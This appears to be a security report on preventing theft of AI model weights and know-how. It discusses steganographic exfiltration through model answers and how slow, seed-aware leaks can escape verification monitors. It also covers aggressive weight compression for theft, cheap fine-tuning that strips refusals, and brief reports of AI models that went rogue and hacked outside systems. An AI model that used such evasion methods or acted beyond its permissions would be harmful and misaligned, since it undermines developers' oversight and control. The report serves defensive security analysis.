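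Outsiders can't tell how many AI companies do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* names preventing the theft of its models as a goal, but that is not evidence about its logs. The first break-in by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for three months, which suggests that AI companies can miss serious events. But it happened in a test that an outside company ran, so it is weak evidence about the logs on Anthropic's own checkpoint store.

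### Weights hidden in a model's answers

A company that serves customers has to let a large stream of model answers out all day. Someone who controls the servers could hide the weights in those answers a little at a time by choosing words according to a code. An accomplice outside would ask ordinary questions and decode the replies. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called steganography. A filter that searches for long strings of numbers or strange wording won't catch a careful attacker, who uses only words the model could plausibly have chosen.

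In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed a way to detect the theft of model weights. They assume that the attacker completely controls the servers that run the model and everything those servers send out. They also assume that the attacker can't alter the log of questions and answers, interfere with a separate verification server, predict which answers it will check, or signal in other ways, such as by delaying replies.

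The method uses the way a language model writes. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible token, which is a word or part of one, and the software picks a token with the help of pseudo-random numbers. Those numbers come from a starting value, the seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed can therefore work out which token an honest server should have picked. The check goes like this:

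1. The log stores each question and answer, the seed, and the exact versions of the model and code.
2. The verification server, which has a trusted copy of the model, selects some answers at random.
3. It runs the question and the whole answer through the model in one pass. This gives the probabilities at every position and takes much less computing than writing the answer again.
4. It uses the seed to score how likely an honest server was to pick each token, and passes suspicious ones to the security team.

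Simply requiring an exact match would raise false alarms. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result and tip a close choice between two tokens. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this left the next token uncertain at only about 2 percent of positions. An attacker who wants to avoid the alarm can hide data only in choices the check would accept:

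hidden bits per token ≤ log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

Without a check, an attacker can hide up to 16 bits in each token from a model with about 65,000 possible tokens. If the check accepts only one token at a position, the attacker can hide nothing there, and if it accepts two, the attacker can hide one bit. If it accepts two tokens at 2 percent of positions and one everywhere else, the attacker can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, one eight-hundredth of the maximum without a check.

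The measured effect was smaller than in this simplified calculation, but still large. Rinberg and colleagues tested four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 questions from real conversations. On the largest model, the check left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity. For a 1-terabyte model on servers that send out 1 terabyte a day, an undetected theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. A real attacker would probably need longer, because the estimate assumes a perfect code. The company might have replaced the model by then.

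The verification server can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The security team may want to find a hundred before drawing a conclusion, which takes a sample of about 12,500 for the same chance.

The number of false alarms the team would face is harder to estimate, because the paper's abstract gives a rate below 1 percent and its introduction gives 0.01 percent. For an honest answer of 500 tokens, a 1 percent rate would mean about five false alarms, while a 0.01 percent rate would mean one in every 20 such answers. A company would need to establish the actual rate before relying on the method.

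*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports a way to reduce false alarms by accumulating evidence across answers. The experiment used 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each of four models in each setting. When the attacker ignored the seed, the detector raised an alarm in every stream, typically within the first 15 answers. It raised no alarms on honest streams, while a simpler rule often went off on honest answers.

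When the attacker accounted for the seed, detection depended on how fast the data leaked and how the model normally behaved. Some of these attacks did not set off the alarm within 250 answers, so an attacker who knows the seed and leaks data slowly may still escape notice.

The check also detects hidden data without stopping it, unless the company holds back each answer until the verification server approves it. Rinberg and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one, and some versions of it could let an attacker hide more data.

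The main limitation is that an insider like Schulte would have no reason to use the answers. A developer with access to the checkpoint store can copy the files directly. A thief might also take encrypted backups from one system and then need to smuggle out only a tiny key. Checking answers would reveal neither theft. The check is most useful against an outsider who has taken over the servers, or an insider who can't use the easier routes. It also needs the kind of protected log that DevLAN lacked.

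### A theft that nobody announces

The CIA learned that its files had been stolen when WikiLeaks published them. Hacking tools can also be discovered without a leak, because using them requires putting them on other people's computers. An antivirus company may find them there, as Kaspersky found the Equation Group's.

A thief who published stolen weights would likewise alert their owner. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) discusses forensic watermarks, hidden marks that could let an owner recognise a stolen copy. These are useful once the owner has something to examine. Similar answers from a rival's model are weak evidence of theft, because the rival may have trained it on the original model's answers without having the weights.

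Sometimes an outside victim provides the warning. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

A foreign government that ran a stolen model in its own data centre might produce no such warning. It could use the model to write software or analyse intercepted messages without anyone outside receiving the weights or knowing that the model was involved. The original files would still be in the checkpoint store, and the company's researchers would go on using them.

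## Does the size of model weights protect them?

Anyone who wants to run a stolen model elsewhere first has to copy it out, and large files take longer to move. The folder of finished hacking tools on the CIA's DevLAN network, called Gold, took up several terabytes. The CIA Task Force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have Gold, partly because its size "made it harder to export". WikiLeaks claimed that it had published only a small part of its archive.

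The Task Force had other reasons too. Gold was better protected than the rest, and WikiLeaks had published older tools from Stash instead of the newer versions in Gold. The better protection alone might explain everything, because Schulte's account was not on the folder's access list, and if he couldn't open the folder, its size made no difference. WikiLeaks could also have held Gold back, so what it published is weak evidence of what it had.

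The Task Force's upper estimate of the loss, 34 terabytes, is hard to reconcile with the argument that size protects model weights. Someone who could remove that much could presumably have removed several terabytes more. The estimate may, however, count everything Schulte might have reached rather than only what he took.

Still, the difference in size was large. The Confluence backup was about 3 gigabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it would take about 24 seconds, while copying a 3-terabyte folder would take nearly seven hours. DevLAN's actual speed isn't public, and Schulte had months in which to copy files, so seven hours might not have stopped him. The example of Gold suggests that size can help, but its effect can't be separated from that of the access list.

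### A large model next to the stolen archives

Many leading developers keep the size of their models secret. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a published size of 1.05 trillion parameters, so it can stand in for a frontier model here:

| Material | Size in terabytes |
|---|---|
| CIA's lowest estimate of its loss | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits per weight | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits per weight | 1.05 |
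| Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits per weight | 2.1 |
| CIA's highest estimate of its loss | 34 |
| Prosecutors' estimate for Harold Martin | at least 50 |

A full checkpoint would be about seven times as large as the 16-bit version.

The CIA's estimates of how much data Schulte took range from about a third of the size of the 4-bit version to enough for 16 copies of the 16-bit version. The estimate for Martin, which Fortune (2016) reported from a court filing, is enough for 23 copies of the 16-bit version. Nakashima's *Government alleges massive theft by NSA contractor* reports that prosecutors said Martin had also taken dozens of computers and storage devices over two decades.

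Spread evenly over twenty years, 50 terabytes comes to about 7 gigabytes a day. At that rate, Martin would have needed five months to take the 8-bit version of the model. He probably took most of the data in the later years, when drives held much more.

A pocket-sized drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second could copy the 8-bit version in under 18 minutes. Size therefore does little to stop someone who can connect a drive to a machine that holds the weights, but it is a much bigger obstacle to someone who has to send them over a network.

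### How long a transfer takes

The basic calculation is:

time = size ÷ speed

For the three versions of the model, it gives:

| Version | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second | At 100 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, 2.1 terabytes | 4.7 hours | 24 days | 243 days |
| 8 bits, 1.05 terabytes | 2.3 hours | 12 days | 122 days |
| 4 bits, 0.53 terabytes | 1.2 hours | 6 days | 61 days |

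One gigabit per second, or 125 megabytes per second, is an ordinary speed for an office network. At that speed, a thief could copy the weights overnight. At 100 kilobytes per second, the copying would take months, giving the company that long to notice.

An egress limit slows the transfer whatever method the thief uses. If only 10 gigabytes can leave in a day, a thief can take no more than that each day, whether they copy the files openly or hide them in a model's answers. The thief will still finish eventually unless somebody notices.

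The cap is hard to set because everything that researchers legitimately take out must also fit under it. To make the theft of 1.05 terabytes take a year, the company would have to limit all outgoing data to 33 kilobytes per second, or about 2.9 gigabytes a day. Researchers in the earlier example took out 200 gigabytes a day, and under a cap that allowed this, a thief could copy out the weights in just over five days.

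The company also has to count every connection through which the weights could leave. If it keeps the model in ten data centres and caps each at 100 kilobytes per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 12 days instead of 122. Engineers moving a new model to another data centre need to send the whole terabyte at once, so they will want an exception to the limit, and a thief could use the same exception.

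Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, along with its Claude Opus 4 model. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them preliminary and more experimental than most of the company's other security measures. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed. The document gives no figures, but this plan implies that the limits were not yet that low.

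To set the limits, Anthropic had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which it said had already helped it detect and respond to problems. It was still trying to reduce exceptions to its security controls in general, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic introduced the limits for a security standard that did not cover insiders who had access to systems that process weights, or who could request that access. An administrator in Schulte's position would have been outside its scope, though the limits might still have slowed him down.

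### Making the weights smaller

If data can only leave slowly, a thief can try to send less of it, but lossless compression doesn't help much. Cloudflare's *Unweight*, a tool for running models faster, makes weights 15 to 22 percent smaller without changing the model's output. Nikulin (2026), in a technical report on the same project, explains why it is hard to do much better. In a common 16-bit format, 8 bits of each weight record its rough magnitude but carry only about 2.6 bits of information. The other 8 bits, which give the sign and the precise value, are almost incompressible. Even perfect lossless compression would therefore leave about 10.6 of the 16 bits, a saving of only about a third.

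The thief doesn't need an exact copy, though. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, published by Davis Brown and colleagues in January 2026, tested how much of a model could be thrown away while leaving the rest repairable. Normal quantization has to leave a model that runs quickly and well straight away, but a thief can get a badly damaged copy out and use time and computing power to repair it afterwards.

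The method works like this:

1. Split the weights of each layer into small groups.
2. Build a codebook of typical groups, and replace each real group with a reference to the nearest entry.
3. Calculate the remaining error and compress that in the same way, up to four times.
4. After the theft, rebuild approximate weights from the codebooks and train the model briefly to restore its abilities.

Brown and colleagues tried this on two small, openly available models from the Qwen2 family, with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They measured what remained with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects:

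| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model gave the best result, losing only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. An earlier workshop version by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, had already claimed up to 16-fold compression.

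The repair used 1 billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01 percent of what the developer had used to train the original model. To check that the repair wasn't teaching the model from scratch, the researchers gave the same training to a model with random weights. It scored 25.6 percent, about the score from guessing on four-option questions. The compressed weights had therefore kept something valuable that the repair alone could not supply.

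The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the smaller model, so the experiment doesn't show whether its size or the shorter training caused the worse result. At about 3 bits, an existing quantization method did as well as the new one.

Frontier models are over a hundred times larger than either of these, and there is little evidence on how well large models compress. The paper suggests that Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, might shrink 160-fold. That estimate rests only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, because the researchers lacked the computing resources to fully test what the model could still do. A multiple-choice exam may also miss damage to harder skills, such as writing a long program, which are probably what a thief would want most. I consider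 14-fold compression a reasonable worry and 160-fold a guess.

If 14-fold compression did work on Mistral Large 4, the file would shrink from 2.1 terabytes to about 150 gigabytes. Sending it at 100 kilobytes per second would take 17 days instead of 243.

### What compression does to the timetable

Brown and colleagues also modelled the theft of a much larger model, based on GPT-4 and assumed to have 1.8 trillion parameters. Their imaginary attacker has taken over the servers that answer customers but can't enter the building with a drive. The attacker uses fake customer accounts to collect answers with the weights hidden in them. The time needed is:

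days = (model size × fraction left after compression) ÷ (daily output per account × number of accounts × share of the output that can hide data)

They allow the attacker up to 200,000 accounts, assumed to be 0.2 percent of daily users, and let a tenth of each answer carry hidden data. Putting those figures into the formula gives:

| What each account receives in a day | Uncompressed | 14 times smaller | 32 times smaller |
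|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 431 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 8.5 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 10 hours | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 16 minutes | 7 minutes |

The paper claims that compression can cut a theft from months to days, which matches the second row. That claim assumes 32-fold compression, more than the researchers tried in the exam tests, and the small model had already lost eight points at 28-fold. But 14-fold compression would still cut the theft in that row from about four months to little more than a week.

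The paper assumes a 0.1 percent chance each day that the company detects the attack. For text alone, an uncompressed theft would then have about one chance in 400 of finishing unnoticed. At 32-fold compression, the chance would be 83 percent. The assumed daily chance of detection stays the same however active the attacker is. The paper acknowledges that its model also leaves out the computing power needed to compress the weights on the company's own servers, which might give the attacker away.

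Defenders can try to make weights harder to compress, but when the researchers retrained a small model so that its weights had fewer patterns to exploit, compression became only 3 to 10 percent harder. The researchers also considered regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. An attacker can undo much of this mathematically. The researchers easily recovered a usable layer, though recovering a whole model was much harder. Neither defence looks strong enough to make up for a loose limit on outgoing data.

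### Making the answers smaller

A company can also compress its legitimate traffic, which lets it set a lower upload limit without inconveniencing anyone. Ryan Greenblatt proposed this in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), written for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. He estimated about a 60 percent chance that restricting uploads and compressing answers would be a useful line of defence, even if it offered no strong guarantee.

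In April 2026, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, measured how far a model's answers can be compressed. In their simplest method, a sender inside the cluster and a receiver outside it run the same small language model. The model predicts each next token, and the sender uses few bits for tokens it predicted well and more for surprising ones. The receiver makes the same predictions, so it can reconstruct the text exactly.

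On real conversations between people and chatbots, this reduced the text to 18 percent of its size as a plain list of tokens. Adding small extensions trained on particular subjects, such as programming or fiction, reduced it to 9 percent. When software chose the extension based only on the user's question, the figure was 10 percent.

A company that is willing to change the wording of answers can compress them further. The researchers asked the large model to rewrite its answers to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the result to between 3 and 4 percent of the original size. Users would receive the shorter answer, which might not matter for a calculation but could for an explanation.

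In the most extreme method, a small model outside the protected area attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The large model inside sends back one bit per question, for a total of ten bits instead of the thousands a full answer would normally take, and the small model uses them to revise its work. Even the questions don't have to cross the boundary, because an identical small model running inside can generate the same ones.

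The exchange let the small model solve some of the problems that it had got wrong and the large model could solve: 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. On the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the benefit came from checking its work. The large model was also given the correct solution when it answered, which it wouldn't have in real use. Rinberg and colleagues therefore offer exact compression as a fallback when the questions fail.

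*Text compression can help secure model weights*, a blog post about this research, estimates how long compression could delay a theft, assuming that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. Without compression, an egress limit just high enough to serve customers would delay a thief by only one day. Compressing the text to 10 percent of its original size would allow a limit ten times lower, and the theft would take ten days. At 3 percent, it would take about a month.

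These are rough guesses about one company. A commenter on the post estimated that 1 to 10 terabytes of text leave each data centre in a day, and that a model is also 1 to 10 terabytes. Another pointed out that if a thief used the entire allowance, every customer request would fail for a day and somebody would notice. A thief who used a tenth of the allowance would be harder to spot but would need ten times as long. But the limit has to be somewhat higher than average traffic to cope with busy periods, and the thief can use the spare capacity.

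The company gains less from compressing its text if the thief compresses the weights. Exact compression makes the text about ten times smaller, while the method tested on the small Qwen2 model made the weights 14 times smaller. If that method works as well on a frontier model, the thief benefits slightly more than the company. To regain the advantage, the company would need to shorten its answers or use the ten-question method for some of them.

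### A cap built into hardware

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the limit with hardware at the edge of the inner zone that holds the weights, so an attacker who had taken over the software inside could not raise it. The draft does not specify the limit, because it depends on the size of the model and how long a theft should take.

It also states that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the company needs other controls. The condition is easier to meet in the draft than at a company that serves the public, because the draft's network has no outside connections and its models work only for the developer's own staff. If the staff need 3 gigabytes of results a day, moving a 1.05-terabyte model out at that rate would take 350 days.

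A company could meet the condition by doing more work inside the zone and sending out only a summary. For instance, software could remove the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. The company could also move machines that need a lot of data from the model into the zone. Both changes reduce the outgoing traffic but put more software next to the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues want as little software there as possible.

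The cap should also reflect the smallest version that a thief would find useful. At the same 3 gigabytes a day, a thief could take a 150-gigabyte compressed copy in 50 days. To make that take a year, the company would have to lower the cap to about 0.4 gigabytes a day. Because nobody knows how well frontier models survive such compression, any cap is partly a guess.

Some legitimate transfers will exceed the cap, and the draft requires the company to carry that data on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which normally exchange large amounts of data during training. The draft speculatively suggests that the sites exchange updates by drive once a day. Drives also bring back the risk of someone walking out with the data, though a stolen drive would be useless without its key.

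### Small models, busy exits and people in the building

A limit on outbound data designed for a trillion-parameter model offers little protection to a small one. An attacker could copy out the 4-gigabyte model described earlier within a 3-gigabyte daily allowance in a day and a third. Companies often add a private adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a model that anyone can download. According to the same blog post, a typical adapter is 10 to 200 megabytes, and an attacker could send one out within a small team's normal traffic in an estimated 20 minutes to 8 hours. To protect files this small, the company has to rely on access controls and encryption.

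High-volume output is a problem even for the largest models. In the earlier timetable, adding speech and video cut the time needed to steal uncompressed weights from 6,000 days to less than four hours. A company that sells video can't lower its output limit to a level suited to text without cutting off customers. It could instead have the model send a short description to a separate video system outside the protected area, so that the video never crosses the boundary. The video system's weights would still need protection, and they might be much smaller.

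An egress limit on the network has no effect on a drive connected directly to the machine. DevLAN had no effective controls on removable drives, so having to copy several terabytes would have inconvenienced a determined insider there but not stopped them. Most AI researchers, by contrast, connect to a distant data centre and can't touch its machines, so they would first have to copy the weights over the network to an office computer. If the limit applies between the data centre and the office, it slows them down too.

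The people who repair and replace the machines don't face that obstacle, since a terabyte of weights fits on one small drive. Many of them work for cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post, argues that a competent espionage team inside Amazon, Microsoft or Google could extract weights from a machine it had unlimited physical access to. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required its partners to have equivalent security, including protection against insiders and approval for access. Outsiders can't check how well those measures work in each data centre.

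## What can a thief do with weights, code or know-how?

A thief who gets files out of a laboratory still has to use them. How much harm follows depends on what equipment the files need, whether their owner can disarm them, how fast they lose value and whether anyone can see them in use. Hacking tools, weights and know-how differ on all four:

| | Hacking tools | Model weights | Code and know-how |
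|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief needs | An ordinary computer and some skill | Powerful processors and software to run the model | Engineers, data and the computing power to train a model |
| Whether the owner can disarm them | Partly, if the software maker fixes the flaw | No, unless they are still encrypted | No |
| How fast they lose value | Quickly on updated computers, slowly on others | As freely available models catch up | In weeks or years, depending on the idea |
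| Whether their use is visible | Often, on the victims' computers | Rarely, if the thief runs the model in private | Rarely, except as a rival's better model |

### EternalBlue and its patch

The best-known tool the Shadow Brokers released was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. An attacker could send malformed messages to a computer and then run programs on it, without the user clicking on anything. After the group published the tool on 14 April 2017, anyone with a laptop and moderate skill could try it.

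Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month earlier, on 14 March. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft. By doing so, the agency gave up a tool it had reportedly used for more than five years, but the stolen copies no longer worked against any computer that had the patch.

Many computers didn't have the patch. On 12 May, 59 days after Microsoft released it, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between Windows computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. Within days it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, largely stopped it by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. Microsoft also issued an emergency patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped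 supporting three years before. In June another program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue. It stole passwords from infected machines too, which let it spread to patched machines on the same network.

WannaCry's victims knew about it because it put a ransom demand on their screens. The NSA seems to have used the tool behind WannaCry for years without being noticed, so a thief who wanted to stay hidden could do the same with a stolen tool.

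### The hardware for a trillion parameters

To run a model at full speed, a thief needs processors with enough memory to hold all its weights:

number of processors ≥ size of the weights ÷ memory per processor

For Mistral Large 4, the 1.05-trillion-parameter model used as an example earlier, the minimum is:

| Version | Processors with 80 gigabytes each | Processors with 141 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|
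| 16 bits, 2.1 terabytes | 27 | 15 |
| 8 bits, 1.05 terabytes | 14 | 8 |
| 4 bits, 0.53 terabytes | 7 | 4 |

The model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling. A common type of server has eight 80-gigabyte processors, 640 gigabytes in total, which would hold the 4-bit version and leave about 110 gigabytes for conversations. At the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier, renting one would cost $16 an hour, or about $11,500 a month. A government or a criminal group could easily afford this. Running thousands of copies at once would take far more hardware, so a thief with one server could do much less with the weights than their owner can.

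A thief willing to accept slow output could use cheaper hardware. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, described a $6,000 machine with no specialised processors that ran DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. It produced 6 to 8 tokens per second, about as fast as a person reads. Such a cheap machine could reach that speed because the model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

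The thief also needs software that can run the model. Free programs can run most openly available models, but a company may not have published its own model's design. Without the company's code, the thief would have to work out the design from the names and dimensions of the tables of numbers in the file. Skilled engineers could probably do this, though it would take time.

### No patch for a stolen model

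A developer can correct the model it runs for customers, but not a stolen copy on someone else's machine. A thief who takes only the weights also doesn't get the safeguards that run as separate programs, such as filters that screen users' questions.

The thief can train away the safeguards in the weights. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, using a single processor and less than $200 per model. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small adapter that made the model comply. On two tests, the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests. Removing the safeguards from a trillion-parameter model would cost more, but still very little compared with what the developer spent training it.

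The closest equivalent to Microsoft's patch would be to repair whatever a thief might attack with the stolen model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, its developer can use it to look for them first and warn the software makers. The developer has to know about the theft, and as with EternalBlue, the repairs protect only people who install them. They also don't prevent uses that don't involve a software flaw, such as analysing intercepted messages.

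### What happened after two leaks

Meta announced its first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that carried the files or helped people download them, but a torrent has no central copy to delete.

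On 10 March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released free software that could run LLaMA on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model. They had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions. The researchers could get the weights from Meta legitimately, so Alpaca may not have depended on the leak. But less than three weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, anyone with the leaked files could do the same training.

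In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral didn't try to force the files offline, and Mensch only suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit the company. Users converted the files back to a 16-bit format, which didn't restore the precision lost in quantization but made the model easier to retrain and to merge with others.

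Neither leak required a break-in, because people outside the company already had both models. The leaks became known because somebody posted the files publicly. They are therefore good evidence of how quickly weights spread and how little the owner can do about it, but they can't show what a thief would do if he wanted to keep the model to himself.

### How long does a stolen model stay ahead?

Stolen weights work as well after a year as on the first day, but their advantage over models that anyone can download shrinks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

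If that held for every use, slowing a thief down would be almost as good as stopping him. Sending out an 8-bit trillion-parameter model at 100 kilobytes per second takes 122 days, as calculated earlier, and by then he could, on average, download an equally good model for free. The average is probably a fair guide for ordinary office work or programming.

The average lag between open and closed models is a poorer guide to dangerous capabilities than to overall ability. Estimates of the lag usually rest on scores that combine many tests, and an open model can match a closed one overall while being much worse at breaking into computers, for example. Some developers limit such abilities on purpose. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has said that the hacking ability of its open model K3.1 Pro is "by design, below what our pipeline can produce", according to thezvi, a newsletter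 on AI. A thief who wanted that ability would gain more from stealing a closed model than the average lag suggests. Moonshot also plans to raise the hacking ability of its open models step by step, so the gap may not last.

The thief's lead over open models also depends on when the theft happens. If open models trail a company's releases by four months, and the company tests a finished model for three months before releasing it, a thief who copies it on the first day of testing has a seven-month lead. Even four months can be enough to do harm. An attacker needs only days to use a newly found software flaw, and WannaCry did its damage two months after a patch was available.

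### What WikiLeaks actually had

The material WikiLeaks published came from a wiki and a code repository, whose closest counterparts in an AI laboratory are its shared documents, code and chat messages. So far this report, like most discussions, has instead compared weights with finished hacking tools.

The CIA documents did damage even without the code, because they helped outsiders rebuild some of the agency's methods and recognise where it had used them. Ten days after the first Vault 7 publication, Cisco, which makes network equipment, announced that its engineers had found a serious flaw in more than 300 models of its switches by reading the documents. Other skilled readers might have found it too, and Cisco didn't yet have a patch. In April 2017 the security company Symantec matched descriptions in the documents to attacks it had been following on at least 40 targets in 16 countries.

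An AI laboratory's documents could be similarly useful. They may record which training methods worked and which failed, so a rival can avoid paying to repeat the failed experiments. They may also describe how the laboratory guards its weights. Linwei Ding, discussed earlier, took documents from Google, and no one has mentioned him taking weights.

### Why know-how is hard to lock up

RAND, an American research organisation, published the most detailed study of this problem in July 2026. It builds on RAND's earlier work on protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 ways in which an attacker might get hold of such knowledge. Most apply to weights as well, including one that matches the Confluence backup closely: "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". Six are new, and five of those involve watching people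 or getting them to talk:

- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- learning it from former employees
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

The sixth is poisoning a model's data so that it later gives away secrets.

A company can keep the weights on a few protected servers, but knowledge of how it made them is in researchers' heads, on their laptops, in slides for managers and in messages between colleagues. Many of its engineers need this knowledge to do their work. Outsiders can infer some of it from a product's behaviour.

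Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone could have given that mechanism away in an overheard phone call. A complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, but the idea that makes it valuable may fit in a few sentences.

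The study describes five levels of protection, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some skill, several days and up to $1,000 | Basic security |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Good business practice, with access limited by need |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal classification, an insider-risk programme, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
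| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Isolated facilities, intensive vetting, limits on travel, remote work and communication |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion | The same kinds of measure, applied more strictly |

Schulte, Martin and Pho would count as level 3 attackers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the measures for the first two levels mostly extend what well-run companies already do, while those for the top two would change researchers' daily work and might require government help. Compartmentation is the main principle at every level, and it has the costs to research described earlier.

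These levels rest on experts' informed guesses, since nobody has a count of how often each method succeeds. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty specialists rated how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker. They thought that several attacks, including those that use exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees, would work even for the weakest attackers.

### Is know-how worth more than weights?

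A thief with the weights can use the model at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a good training method can be worth more in the long run, because it improves every model the thief trains afterwards. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, someone who gained a full year of progress would need only this share of the computing power for the same result:

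(1/2)^(12/8) ≈ 35 percent

The estimate covers all progress, though, including the large part that researchers published. A thief could gain less from one company's secrets, and nobody has measured how much. Many secrets also lose their value quickly, because a rival may find the same method independently within weeks or a better one may replace it.

Know-how is also of little direct use to someone who can't act on it. A criminal group could rent a server and run stolen weights, but it couldn't train a frontier model from a stolen recipe. It might sell the recipe to a company or government that could. For a well-funded rival with its own data centres, the recipe may be more valuable than the weights. Its use would be hard to prove, because a rival whose models suddenly improve can say that its own researchers had the idea.

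### The recorder behind the television

In October 2026 federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device in company conference* (Tucker, 2026) describes the criminal complaint. On 30 September the company found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room had no security camera, but cameras elsewhere had allegedly shown Alfozan near it almost a dozen times that month, although he had no authority to enter. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which allegedly recorded him going in and checking behind the television. According to the complaint, staff also found a second, similar recorder in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification.

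These are allegations. Alfozan had entered no reported plea by 14 October, and prosecutors had not alleged a motive or that any foreign government directed him, according to Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. The ticket, to Saudi Arabia, was for three days after his arrest. Prosecutors cited it in arguing to keep the case sealed until then, but it doesn't show what the recorder was for. The recorder's contents were encrypted when OpenAI found it, and the public documents don't show whether anyone has read them.

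OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. But according to the complaint, the room hosted meetings on confidential technical and strategic matters. An hour of speech recorded at 24 kilobits per second takes up about 11 megabytes, roughly a fifty-thousandth of the size of the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4. None of the limits on outgoing data discussed earlier would stop a file that small, and someone could also carry a recorder out in a pocket without using the network.

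### Anthropic's chat messages

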